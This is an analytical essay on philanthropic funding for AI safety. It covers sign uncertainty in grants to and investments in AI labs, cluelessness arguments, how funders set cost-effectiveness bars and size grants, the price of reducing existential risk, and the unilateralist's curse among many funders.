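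The benefits are no easier to confirm. One commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the partnership had led to good changes, but that she couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. Another thought the grant had proved worthwhile when OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. Someone replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time, and that the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work in 2024.

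Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. That comparison requires guessing how a hypothetical company would have behaved. Open Philanthropy had planned to check whether its partnership made concrete differences to OpenAI, but even if it had found clear differences, it would not have learned how quickly AI would have advanced without OpenAI.

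### The investments in Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first outside investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures. About a year later, Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through FTX in non-voting shares.

Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early strategy. His giving also rises with his wealth. If AI advances quickly, his shares should do well just when he thinks safety work most needs money.

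This defence limits the credit Tallinn can claim as well as the blame. If other investors would have supplied the same money, his investment neither sped up Anthropic's work nor made its safety research possible. In that case, it mattered because some of the profits go to safety, it may have given him influence, and it signalled approval. Tallinn concedes that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit. At least one other potential investor declined largely to avoid signalling approval, and Tallinn hesitated for the same reason. He still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused, but he accepts that the difference may become apparent later.

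One critic thought donors and researchers should have worked together to stop another company of this kind from starting. Tallinn's defence is about what would have happened if one investor had stayed out, while the critic had in mind a whole community withholding its money, staff and goodwill. Both could be right, because Anthropic might have been much weaker without the community's support even if one investor's refusal would have changed nothing. But by refusing, the community would have lost any influence it had over the company.

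Karnofsky disputes even the case for a general refusal. He thinks that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away from AI companies, progress would have slowed only slightly and the result would have been worse overall, because many of the remaining developers do not want to slow down. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

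Tallinn agreed with the critic that nobody had established whether the safety work he paid for made up for the extra competition. "Sign uncertainty sucks", he wrote, and added that it comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund debates its grants. Even complete records of what Anthropic has done since 2021 could not settle the question, because its rivals were responding to Anthropic and one another.

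### Estimates of the chance of net harm

A few people in the field have published guesses about how often this work helps. Their figures don't include the chance that a project has no effect, which Wiblin thinks is by far the most likely result.

| Who | When | What they were judging | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker | 2023 | Any one action to improve the long-term future | At most about 60–70% |
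| Wiblin | July 2025 | Work such as alignment and security, looking back in 20 to 50 years | About 60% |
| Karnofsky | July 2025 | One person's project, judged by its effect on the whole future | Barely above 50% |
| Schmied | June 2026 | AI safety as a whole so far | Perhaps 60% |

These people disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Karnofsky accepted that 60% was more reasonable for someone hoping for a smaller, nearer-term effect. He used a figure close to 50% for effects over billions of years, and thought the same figure would apply to bed nets. In his experience, people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and each new consideration tends to move the estimate closer to 50%.

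None of the four calculated a figure from past results. The grantmaker warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers and thought almost anything between 50% and 90% was defensible. The Long-Term Future Fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants, though it was working on this. Schmied said new arguments could easily change his estimate.

Better records would help only up to a point. A funder would need to know the true effects of about 100 grants to distinguish a 60% success rate from an even chance with ordinary statistical confidence, and about 10,000 to distinguish a 51% rate. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report covered only 327 grants, and nobody knows the long-run effect of any of them.

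Funding many projects can make the whole programme more likely to help than any one of them. Suppose each grant independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that the programme does more good than harm is about 58% with 101 grants, 74% with 1,001 and 98% with 10,001. Karnofsky agreed with Wiblin that doubling all the work on AI safety would probably have a better than 51% chance of helping, even if each person's contribution did not.

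The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker pointed out that real grants are less reassuring because one very bad grant can cancel all the good ones, and because grants that share an assumption can do harm together. For example, all training programmes would do harm if new researchers mostly speed up AI. This may be why Schmied gives only 60% to a field with far more than 100 projects.

### What a 51% chance is worth

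A grant only slightly more likely to help than to harm can still have a high expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding whether the 8 billion people now alive survive. If it could only help, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming whenever it matters, its expected value is 2% of that, or 1,600 lives. That is still more than three times the 500 deaths that the safe grant considered earlier would prevent for the same money.

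The advantage disappears if the grant has only a one-in-a-million chance of mattering, because it then saves 160 lives in expectation. It also disappears if the harm is more than about 4% larger than the gain, because by the break-even formula, a project with a 51% chance of helping then does more harm than good in expectation. The harm and gain are set equal in the extinction example, but a campaign's backlash could easily do 10% more harm than its success would do good.

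Small errors in the probability matter too. At 50.3%, the $1 million grant is about as good as the safe one, and at 49.9% it is expected to lose 160 lives. A funder who picks out the slightly positive projects from a large pool will also tend to overestimate them, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. If the funder starts from an even chance and gives its own estimate a weight of 0.2, as in titotal's simulation of speculative projects, 51% becomes 50.2%. The grant is then expected to save only 320 lives, so the funder should choose the safe one.

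A funder can act on a 51% chance that a grant will help only if it has some reason to trust the extra percentage point above 50%. It might have such a reason if it had found a specific way for the project to help and had checked the most likely ways the project could do harm. A general feeling that safety work is good would not be enough.

### When no probability seems justified

Some philosophers doubt that funders can justify any figure for effects on the far future. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about the effects of our actions. She calls the first simple cluelessness, and thinks it harmless. For example, helping someone across a road may slightly change the timing of other people's lives, and so change which children are born and everything those children do. But there is no more reason to expect a future tyrant if you help than if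 you don't, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

A funder faces complex cluelessness when there are specific reasons to think a grant will help, specific reasons to think it will harm, and no clear way to weigh them. A grant for alignment research might prevent an AI takeover, speed up AI or help a dictator. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so the funder can't assume they cancel out.

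A funder can use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a grant will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and every probability of success from 45% to 60% seems equally defensible. Its expected value is between −10 and 20 units. Buchak's rule for ambiguity aversion, with a weight of 0.25 on the best case, values the grant at −2.5 units, so the funder refuses it. Under a stricter rule, the funder may prefer one option only if it is better at every probability in the range, so the funder can prefer neither making the grant nor refusing it. Adding a sure benefit of 5 units wouldn't change this, because the range would still run from −5 to 25.

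Mogensen has argued that, on plausible assumptions about the evidence, an impartial donor who accepts both imprecise probabilities and the stricter rule cannot prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Both charities affect the far future in ways nobody can work out, and those effects may matter much more than the lives that bed nets save.

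DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, takes the argument further. He claims that an impartial reason to prefer one action must be a reason to expect better total consequences, as we would judge them if we could consider every possibility. But many possible consequences have never occurred to us, and we understand others only in outline. If our understanding is too coarse, we have no grounds for saying which action we would prefer if we could consider them all. He believes this is true of every pair of actions, and therefore that an impartial concern for all consequences never favours one over another.

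DiGiovanni (2025) argued in an earlier essay, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, that ordinary expected value cannot deal with futures we have not conceived of. A funder who knows the possible outcomes but is unsure which will happen can assign each one a value and a probability. But if the funder cannot describe an outcome, any value the funder assigns to it is arbitrary.

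The philosophers Greaves and William MacAskill have replied that unawareness is just more uncertainty, and that we can still weigh possibilities we understand poorly. MacAskill has also suggested that effects we can't foresee should cancel out in expectation, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is different from knowing that both are equally likely. Each new consideration we discover changes what we should expect of those we haven't discovered.

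Gregory Lewis defends acting on best guesses because he thinks our judgments about what helps are at least slightly better than chance, which would be enough to choose between options. DiGiovanni thinks these judgments might instead reflect which ideas people find interesting. Nobody has tested judgments about effects on the scale of civilisations, so the evidence for Lewis's claim comes from forecasts of much nearer and more familiar events.

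Another objection is that a funder with no preference between two options can end up wasting money. Suppose it cannot compare a $1 million grant to group A with a grant to group B. It may swap the grant to A for the grant to B, and then swap that for a $900,000 grant to A. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they lose $100,000 of funding for group A. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes the funder should ignore its earlier choices when it makes a new one. A funder that remembers giving up the $1 million grant can refuse the second swap.

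Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that we do not call people clueless for making everyday decisions without precise models or full knowledge of the possibilities. DiGiovanni would call someone clueless only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. DiGiovanni thinks that efforts to improve the whole future meet this condition, partly because people who attempt them have so often found that a new consideration reversed whether their work seemed to help or harm.

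*A case for ignoring unawareness* adds that a funder must choose what to believe before seeing any evidence and how much to value each outcome. Either choice can make the answer imprecise even if the funder is aware of every possibility, and there may be no correct choice. If so, becoming aware of more possible consequences would not remove the imprecision, and a funder needs some way to act despite it.

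These replies seem more persuasive when a funder has a limited aim than when it considers the whole future. A funder who wants to prevent deaths from an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years can study how companies use safety tests and how legislators respond to campaigns. The example of a 51% chance counted only people alive today and still favoured the grant. With Wiblin's 60%, the same grant would save 16,000 lives in expectation. But the funder should then acknowledge this limited aim and compare the grant with other ways to save people alive today. DiGiovanni notes that leaving out consequences we are clueless about may favour causes with nearer benefits, such as global health.

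Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument gives a funder no reason for caution. Refusing a grant also has unknown effects on the far future, so a funder who can't compare paying with refusing has no impartial reason to choose either. The funder can still follow other values, such as honesty and compassion, which DiGiovanni thinks still matter. It might also want to save money until the situation is clearer, provided it can justify saving without another arbitrary guess.

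### Avoiding goals of uncertain sign

In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Open Philanthropy wrote that it often chose not to prioritise a goal, even one that might have been achievable, because it was unsure whether achieving it would help or harm. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

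Open Philanthropy illustrated the effect of possible harm with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. Open Philanthropy presented this as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The riskier grant still has positive expected value, so a funder would refuse it only if 20 units was too little for the money.

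Open Philanthropy preferred to fund research into which goals would help, training for people who might work on AI policy, and better advice for governments and companies. It also supported a few goals it had come to think were good, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are safe.

Research of this kind can make an uncertain goal worth pursuing. Suppose a law is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and a campaign would get it passed. Campaigning at once has an expected value of zero. If a study can correctly tell whether the law would do good or harm 70% of the time, its result will be favourable in half of all cases, and the expected value of the law after a favourable result will be (0.70 × 100) − (0.30 × 100) = 40 units. Campaigning only after a favourable result is therefore worth 20 units, before the costs of the study and the campaign.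 If the study is right only 51% of the time, the plan is worth 1 unit. A funder who shares Karnofsky's doubts about predicting the far future should expect little from research on far-future effects, though research on nearer effects might do better.

Training and advice do not avoid the problem either. Karnofsky argued in the interview with 80,000 Hours that giving a government more options is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power or how they will use those options. By 2020, Open Philanthropy had been unsure whether work would help or harm more often in policy than in technical research. By 2025, Karnofsky thought that even alignment research could do harm in the same way, because what it suggested about the difficulty of alignment would influence policy.

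It is hard to tell whether Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, still follows the 2020 practice. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered funding for research on the pros and cons of policies, including work arguing that a proposal would be unwise. It asked applicants to identify serious downside risks, but did not require projects to be free of them. This fits the organisation's earlier interest in finding out which goals help. However, the request did not repeat the statement that the organisation often avoids goals when it is unsure whether they would help or harm.

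The organisation has since changed how it finds grants and who makes them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient closed the request because good applications were not arriving, and its staff could instead spend more time looking for important gaps and recruiting people to fill them. A funder who designs projects itself has to judge which goals are good before anyone applies. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* announced that Watney would take over its work on US AI policy from Muehlhauser. Watney wants philanthropy to have "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and people ready to debate the tradeoffs, which is compatible with the 2020 approach. But the announcement does not cover what his team will do when vetting leaves it unclear whether a goal would help or harm. To know whether Coefficient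 still passes over such goals, an outsider would need to see which proposals it turned down and why.

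## When is a grant refused for doing harm, and when for costing too much?

A funder should refuse a grant with negative expected impact even if someone else offers to pay for it. It should also refuse a grant that would do some good if the same money would do more good elsewhere. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Zabel contrasted harmful applications with those that were merely "not cost-effective enough". But many refusals involve both reasons. Suppose a funder requires at least 15 units of good per million dollars, and three groups each ask for $1 million.

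| Project | Expected gain | Expected harm | Expected impact | Would it pass if the bar were 5? | Would it pass if it did no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign run by novices | 30 | 40 | −10 | No | Yes |
| A campaign run by professionals | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| A textbook | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |

The funder refuses all three. It could truthfully say that it turned the professionals down because of the possible backlash, or because they offered too little for the money. But telling other funders that the campaign was harmful would mislead them, because a funder with a lower bar should support it.

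### Where the bar comes from

The bar for a grant is the value of the best other use of the money. Suppose a funder has $10 million and finds four projects that cost $5 million each and would do 8, 5, 3 and 1 units of good per million dollars. It funds the first two. Any new project would have to replace the one that does 5 units per million, so the bar is 5. If the budget grows to $15 million, the funder adds the project that does 3 units per million, and the bar falls to 3. If a project that does 6 units per million then becomes available, the funder drops the one that does 3, and the bar returns to 5.

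The best other use of the money may also come later. If the funder with $15 million expects to find projects next year that do 4 units per million, it should save its last $5 million, and this year's bar is 4 units per million. What money can achieve next year depends partly on how soon transformative AI arrives.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes the same reasoning across causes. The organisation funds the strongest opportunities first and shifts money between causes until the last dollar does roughly as much good in each. The bar for funding falls when the organisation has more money and rises when there are more good projects. In either case, the funder should refuse a project with negative expected impact, because it would fail even if the bar were zero.

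### How large should a grant be?

A funder also has to decide how much to give. Suppose a campaign that receives x million dollars does 12√x units of good and 2x units of harm. Quadrupling the money only doubles the good, because the campaigners do the most useful things first. The harm grows in proportion to the money, perhaps because each new round of advertising annoys more legislators.

expected impact = 12√x − 2x

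impact of the next dollar, per million = 6 ÷ √x − 2

| Size of grant | Good | Harm | Expected impact | Impact of the next dollar, per million | Harm as a share of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 17% |
| $4 million | 24 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 33% |
| $9 million | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 50% |
| $16 million | 48 | 32 | 16 | −0.5 | 67% |
| $36 million | 72 | 72 | 0 | −1 | 100% |

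If the bar is 1 unit per million dollars, the funder should give $4 million, because another $5 million would add only 2 units here but at least 5 elsewhere. If the money had no other use, the bar would be zero and the best grant would be $9 million. Each dollar beyond that does more harm than good, so lowering the bar never justifies a grant above $9 million. Above $36 million, the campaign does more harm than good overall, even though its first $4 million was well spent.

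A funder who looks only at the average can miss this. The $4 million and $16 million grants both do 16 units of good on balance, so the last $12 million adds no net good. The larger grant still seems to meet the bar, because it averages 1 unit per million.

Overlooking the harm is worse. A funder who kept the bar at 1 but counted only the good would give $36 million, the amount at which the campaign's harm cancels out its good. A funder who counted harm double would give $1.4 million at the same bar, and only $2.25 million if the bar fell to zero. Even with an almost unlimited budget, this second funder could give less than a risk-neutral funder who was short of money.

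### Why projects get only part of what they ask for

The cautious commenter in the 2023 discussion suggested that projects may sometimes get less than they could use because the ratio of risk to benefit rises with scale. In the example, the ratio rises from 17% at $1 million to 100% at $36 million. But the funder would also stop at $4 million if the campaign did no harm and the bar were 3 units per million, because the next dollar would then do good at exactly that rate. Someone who saw only the size of the grant couldn't tell whether harm had limited it.

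The ratio can also fall as a project grows. Suppose a campaign does 8 units of harm as soon as anyone notices it, and none after that. Its expected impact is 12√x − 8, so it does net harm if it gets less than about $440,000, and at a bar of 1 the best grant is $36 million. Extra money might also reduce the harm by paying for a lawyer or an experienced press officer. A funder who cut such a project's budget as a precaution could make it more dangerous. The commenter's explanation works for projects where more money mainly brings more exposure, but works poorly for groups that need a certain size to be competent.

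Ordinary diminishing returns are a better supported explanation for partial grants. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (Karnofsky, early 2023) reports that when the organisation ranked its past grants, it sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant much higher than the next $1 million. Karnofsky attributed this to diminishing returns to extra money for the same project. Rising harm may still explain some partial grants, particularly for public campaigns, but nobody has shown that it explains most of them.

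### Raising the bar after FTX collapsed

Open Philanthropy made that ranking because money had suddenly become scarcer. FTX's collapse in November 2022 removed another large funder, shares in Meta had fallen, and the number of people seeking longtermist grants was growing. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a higher bar for funding.

Its team leaders ranked nearly all their grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by funders linked to FTX. They compared grants in pairs, asking which they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided them into tiers, and the organisation then chose a cut-off it could afford. At a real investment return of 5% a year, spending 8% of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in about 50. Under the new policy, spending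 could roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate.

About 40% of the past spending was in tiers that Open Philanthropy would still fund. Another 30% was in a tier it would fund only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the spending would still qualify, and he stressed that the grants in the other 45% had not been bad.

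The grants were the same as before, so Open Philanthropy would have refused nearly half of its earlier spending because of cost alone. This is hard to reconcile with the view that large funders mainly consider whether a project helps or harms, though that view may have been more accurate in early 2022, when money was plentiful. A funder with a bar near zero refuses mostly useless or harmful projects. If it raises the bar, it also refuses many good ones. The share of refusals due to harm can therefore fall sharply when a budget shrinks, even if the applications stay the same.

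Karnofsky thought it would be better in theory to estimate the value per dollar of each grant and of future grants, and to fund any grant that beat the least valuable one the organisation would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but never trusted the results enough to override the informal method.

The 2023 bar no longer applies. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. It still expects to refuse many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. Because it is short of staff, the time a grant takes to investigate also matters. If a $50,000 grant takes as long to investigate as a $5 million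 one, a funder may refuse the small grant even though each dollar of it would do more good.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund's next dollar would buy

The Long-Term Future Fund had to raise its bar too. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score exceeded a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. That month, the fund showed donors what more money would buy by blending real applications into fictional ones. The fund would probably support each project below only if it raised about the amount listed over six months.

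| Money raised | Typical project that the fund could add | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Four months' funding for an important senior contractor at a top AI safety organisation | $40,000 |
| $1 million | A four-month stipend to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a series of blog posts about AI | $15,000 |
| $7.5 million | A project-management workshop for staff of longtermist organisations | $10,000 |
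| $10 million | Travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't find especially valuable | $2,000 |

The projects lower in the table look less useful but no more dangerous, as we should expect if cost decides most cases near the bar. We can't tell from the table how many applications were harmful, because the fund would never pay for a project it expected to do net harm, however much it raised. With $10 million, the managers might also have preferred to start their own projects, which could have been a better use of the money than the applications in the last row.

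The managers considered harm and value partly together. Linch Zhang, who wrote the account with Parikh, said signs of dishonesty or a "high-downside grant" would count against a borderline applicant. Such an applicant might miss the threshold even if the managers thought the project would probably do more good than harm.

These thresholds are also historical, because the fund's managers have decided to close it. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons, including that some of the most exciting grants created legal or reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time. One manager had begun choosing what to consider based partly on what the charity could handle. A funder in that position may turn down a helpful, inexpensive project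 because of the trouble it would cause the funder.

### Coefficient's multiplier

Coefficient measures its bar for global health in units equal to the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It values a year of healthy life at 100,000 of these units, so its bar of 2,000 units per dollar meant paying at most $50 for each healthy year.

One of Coefficient Giving's examples is a $350,000 grant to develop a cheap, portable scanner for lead in paint. Its staff estimated the chances that the scanner would pass official tests, that regulators would use it, and that they would then get lead out of paint. They expected the project to reduce the world's burden of lead poisoning by 0.16%, or 23,000 years of healthy life, which is about 6,500 units of value per dollar. Coefficient Giving would also accept a 10% chance of 30,000 units per dollar, which it values the same as a near-certain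 3,000, so it is risk-neutral about failure, at least in this part of its work.

The 2,000-fold bar is out of date. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) says the bar had risen to about 2,100 in 2023, when assets had fallen and staff were finding better opportunities, and was being lowered slightly to 2,000. In July 2026, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut to about 1,000, or $100 for a year of healthy life. The organisation lowered the bar mainly because it expects much more money to reach global health in later years. It wants to save more lives now, while doing so is cheaper, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money. A project worth 1,500 units per dollar would have failed in June and passed in August, while a project that does net harm would have failed in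 both months because its return is negative.

The cost-effectiveness estimates are less precise than the bar. In 2025, researchers from Coefficient and GiveWell assessed a sample of each other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient's own riskier grants came out roughly three times as cost-effective under its method as under GiveWell's. A policy grant that Coefficient puts at 2,400 might be worth only 800 by GiveWell's method, below even the new bar. For a grant like this, the choice of method can matter more than halving the bar. Coefficient gives both views equal weight when it converts between the two teams' units.

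### The price of a small cut in existential risk

For existential risk, a comparable measure is the cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points. In early 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AMA* that she was trying to estimate how much risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" could buy. She had discussed the project that January with Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Her rough estimate was $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points.

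Cotra based the figure on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. That research could absorb a lot of money, and she meant the figure to be conservative. She thought at the time that work on AI was more cost-effective. A funder that could always fall back on buying risk reduction at $20 billion per 0.01 points should therefore refuse to pay more, and should set a lower limit if it has better options.

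Other people guessed much lower prices in an online discussion in November 2021. One was comfortable paying about $100 million to cut risk by 0.01 percentage points, leaned towards paying up to $300 million when a grant was urgent, and leaned against $1 billion. Another thought $1 billion was reasonable. If 8 billion people are alive, a cut of 0.01 points saves 800,000 of them in expectation, so we can convert each price into a cost per life.

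| Price of a 0.01-point cut | Where it comes from | Cost per life saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A price one person was comfortable paying in 2021 | $125 |
| $670 million | The price at which Rethink Priorities found such work ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets | About $830 |
| $1 billion | Another guess from 2021 | $1,250 |
| $20 billion | Cotra's conservative estimate | $25,000 |

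Rethink Priorities left out the far future when it compared work to reduce catastrophic risk with malaria nets, but it assumed how much that work reduces risk and did not measure what any project achieves.

The 2021 guesses have an even weaker basis. The person who named $100 million inferred that price from a project that funders had recently become willing to support. Someone else got $34–340 million by assuming that Long-Term Future Fund grants were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants, but warned that this was the wrong way to find the answer. These figures mostly reflect how generous funders already felt while FTX's money still seemed secure. In 2022, the first person added that the estimates were off the cuff and probably too low.

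Any of these prices would be hard to use to judge a small grant, because no grantmaker can tell apart the tiny chances of success they require. At $100 million per 0.01 points, a $37,000 grant must have at least a one-in-27-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and at $20 billion the chance need only be one in 5.4 billion.

The price of reducing risk is even less stable when a programme could do harm. Suppose a $100 million programme has a 60% chance of lowering existential risk by 0.03 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.02. In expectation it lowers the risk by 0.01 points, so the price is $100 million per 0.01 points. If the chance of lowering the risk is only 50%, the price doubles to $200 million. At 40% the expected effect is zero, so the programme is not worth funding at any price.

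### What should a whole society spend?

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which US regulators value an average American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk were spread over 20 years, people should be willing to pay about 5% of GDP each year to remove it, even if they gave future generations no weight. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

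How much society should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, risk falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar removes less and some risk always remains. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

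The main result seems too high given Jones's own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP. The draft appears to count one year of cost but ten years of benefit. If we count all ten years of cost, the first 1% of a year's GDP removes about 0.7% of the removable risk, which is worth only about 0.4% of a year's GDP, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

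Even then, society might be spending too little. At $10 million per life, a 0.01-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about $340 billion to 340 million Americans. Jones's main case assumes that such a cut costs more than $1 trillion, over a thousand times the highest of the 2021 guesses. If projects could achieve it for $1 billion, they would be worth hundreds of times their cost. Jones concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion. That could be too much if the price of reducing risk rose quickly as spending grew several hundredfold, and nobody knows how quickly it would rise.

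Jones's estimate does not set a threshold for philanthropic grants. Society can pay for safety by giving up ordinary consumption, but a philanthropist has a limited fund and must compare each grant with others. So a philanthropist can reasonably refuse a project that a government should support.

The model assumes that extra money always lowers the risk, so it also leaves out harmful spending. If spending can backfire, putting a higher value on lives does not justify an unlimited budget. In the campaign example, if each unit of good and each unit of harm matters ten times as much as we thought, and the value of the money's other uses stays the same, the best grant rises from $4 million to about $8.2 million. It never exceeds $9 million, however highly we value the lives at stake, because the backlash puts the same lives at risk.

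### The Resolution grant

In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution is a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving that wants to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental alignment research. It also hopes to learn whether alignment is harder than people expect, which would be useful even if its own methods failed. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the news a month after Resolution was established and quoted Berger calling the grant Coefficient's biggest for technical AI safety.

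The total includes a $108 million base grant and $52 million that depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. These conditions mainly protect Coefficient from paying too much. If Resolution can't find enough good researchers, the $52 million would achieve little, and Coefficient could spend it elsewhere. Resolution can also pass on a small part of the base grant to outside researchers, which helps if their work becomes a better use of the money than its own.

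A large first grant makes sense if small ones would achieve disproportionately little. Resolution believes it needs a critical mass of excellent researchers who work closely together and have plenty of computing power. Suppose $40 million would produce 10 units of good and $160 million would produce 80. A funder who started with the smaller grant and judged the project by its results would see 0.25 units per million dollars, although the full plan would produce 0.5. The square-root curve in the campaign example would be misleading here, because returns rise before they fall. Coefficient doesn't think every organisation should grow, so its decision depends on its confidence in this team and plan.

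Growth could also bring new harms. Resolution does not plan any large training runs, which limits one way it might speed up AI. But the salaries it offers are well above those at universities and other non-profits, and may draw people away from safety work where they would have done more good. Those people would still count as successful hires, so to tell whether the extra $52 million was helping, Coefficient would need to know what they would otherwise have done.

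## What changes when many funders judge the same project?

A funder that refuses a harmful project does not prevent the harm if another funder pays for it. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each funder that considers it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly backing it. If five funders consider it, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With fifty funders, the chance is 99.5%.

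Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They describe cases in which everyone wants the common good, but the most optimistic person decides what happens. For instance, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

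### How the curse works

In the model, N people can each start a project whose true value is V. Each person estimates V with a random error and starts the project if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. One person rightly holds back from a harmful project with probability F(−V), so the chance that somebody starts it is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the project would do 10 units of harm. The chance that at least one person starts it is 16% with one person, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. If the project would do 30 units of harm, the chance with ten people is only about 1%, because someone would have to make a much larger error. The curse therefore mostly leads people to start mildly harmful projects, unless they also make larger errors when the stakes are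 higher.

Real funders read the same research and consult the same experts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They can also tell one another what they find. The table shows how both of these change the chance that a harmful project gets money, if each funder, judging alone, has a 10% chance of backing it.

| What the funders do | Five funders | Fifty funders |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, with unrelated errors | 41% | 99.5% |
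| Judge alone, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 29% | 65% |
| Judge alone, with identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Read a warning that cuts each funder's chance of error to 2% | 10% | 64% |
| Average their estimates, with unrelated errors | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| Average their estimates, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 5% | 4% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse because they make fifty funders behave more like one. But they also make second opinions less useful, since averaging fifty estimates is then hardly better than averaging five.

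### Allowing for the other funders

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The most obvious way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before acting. That may fail because people can't identify the others who could act, because the information is dangerous to share, or because they still disagree after hearing everything.

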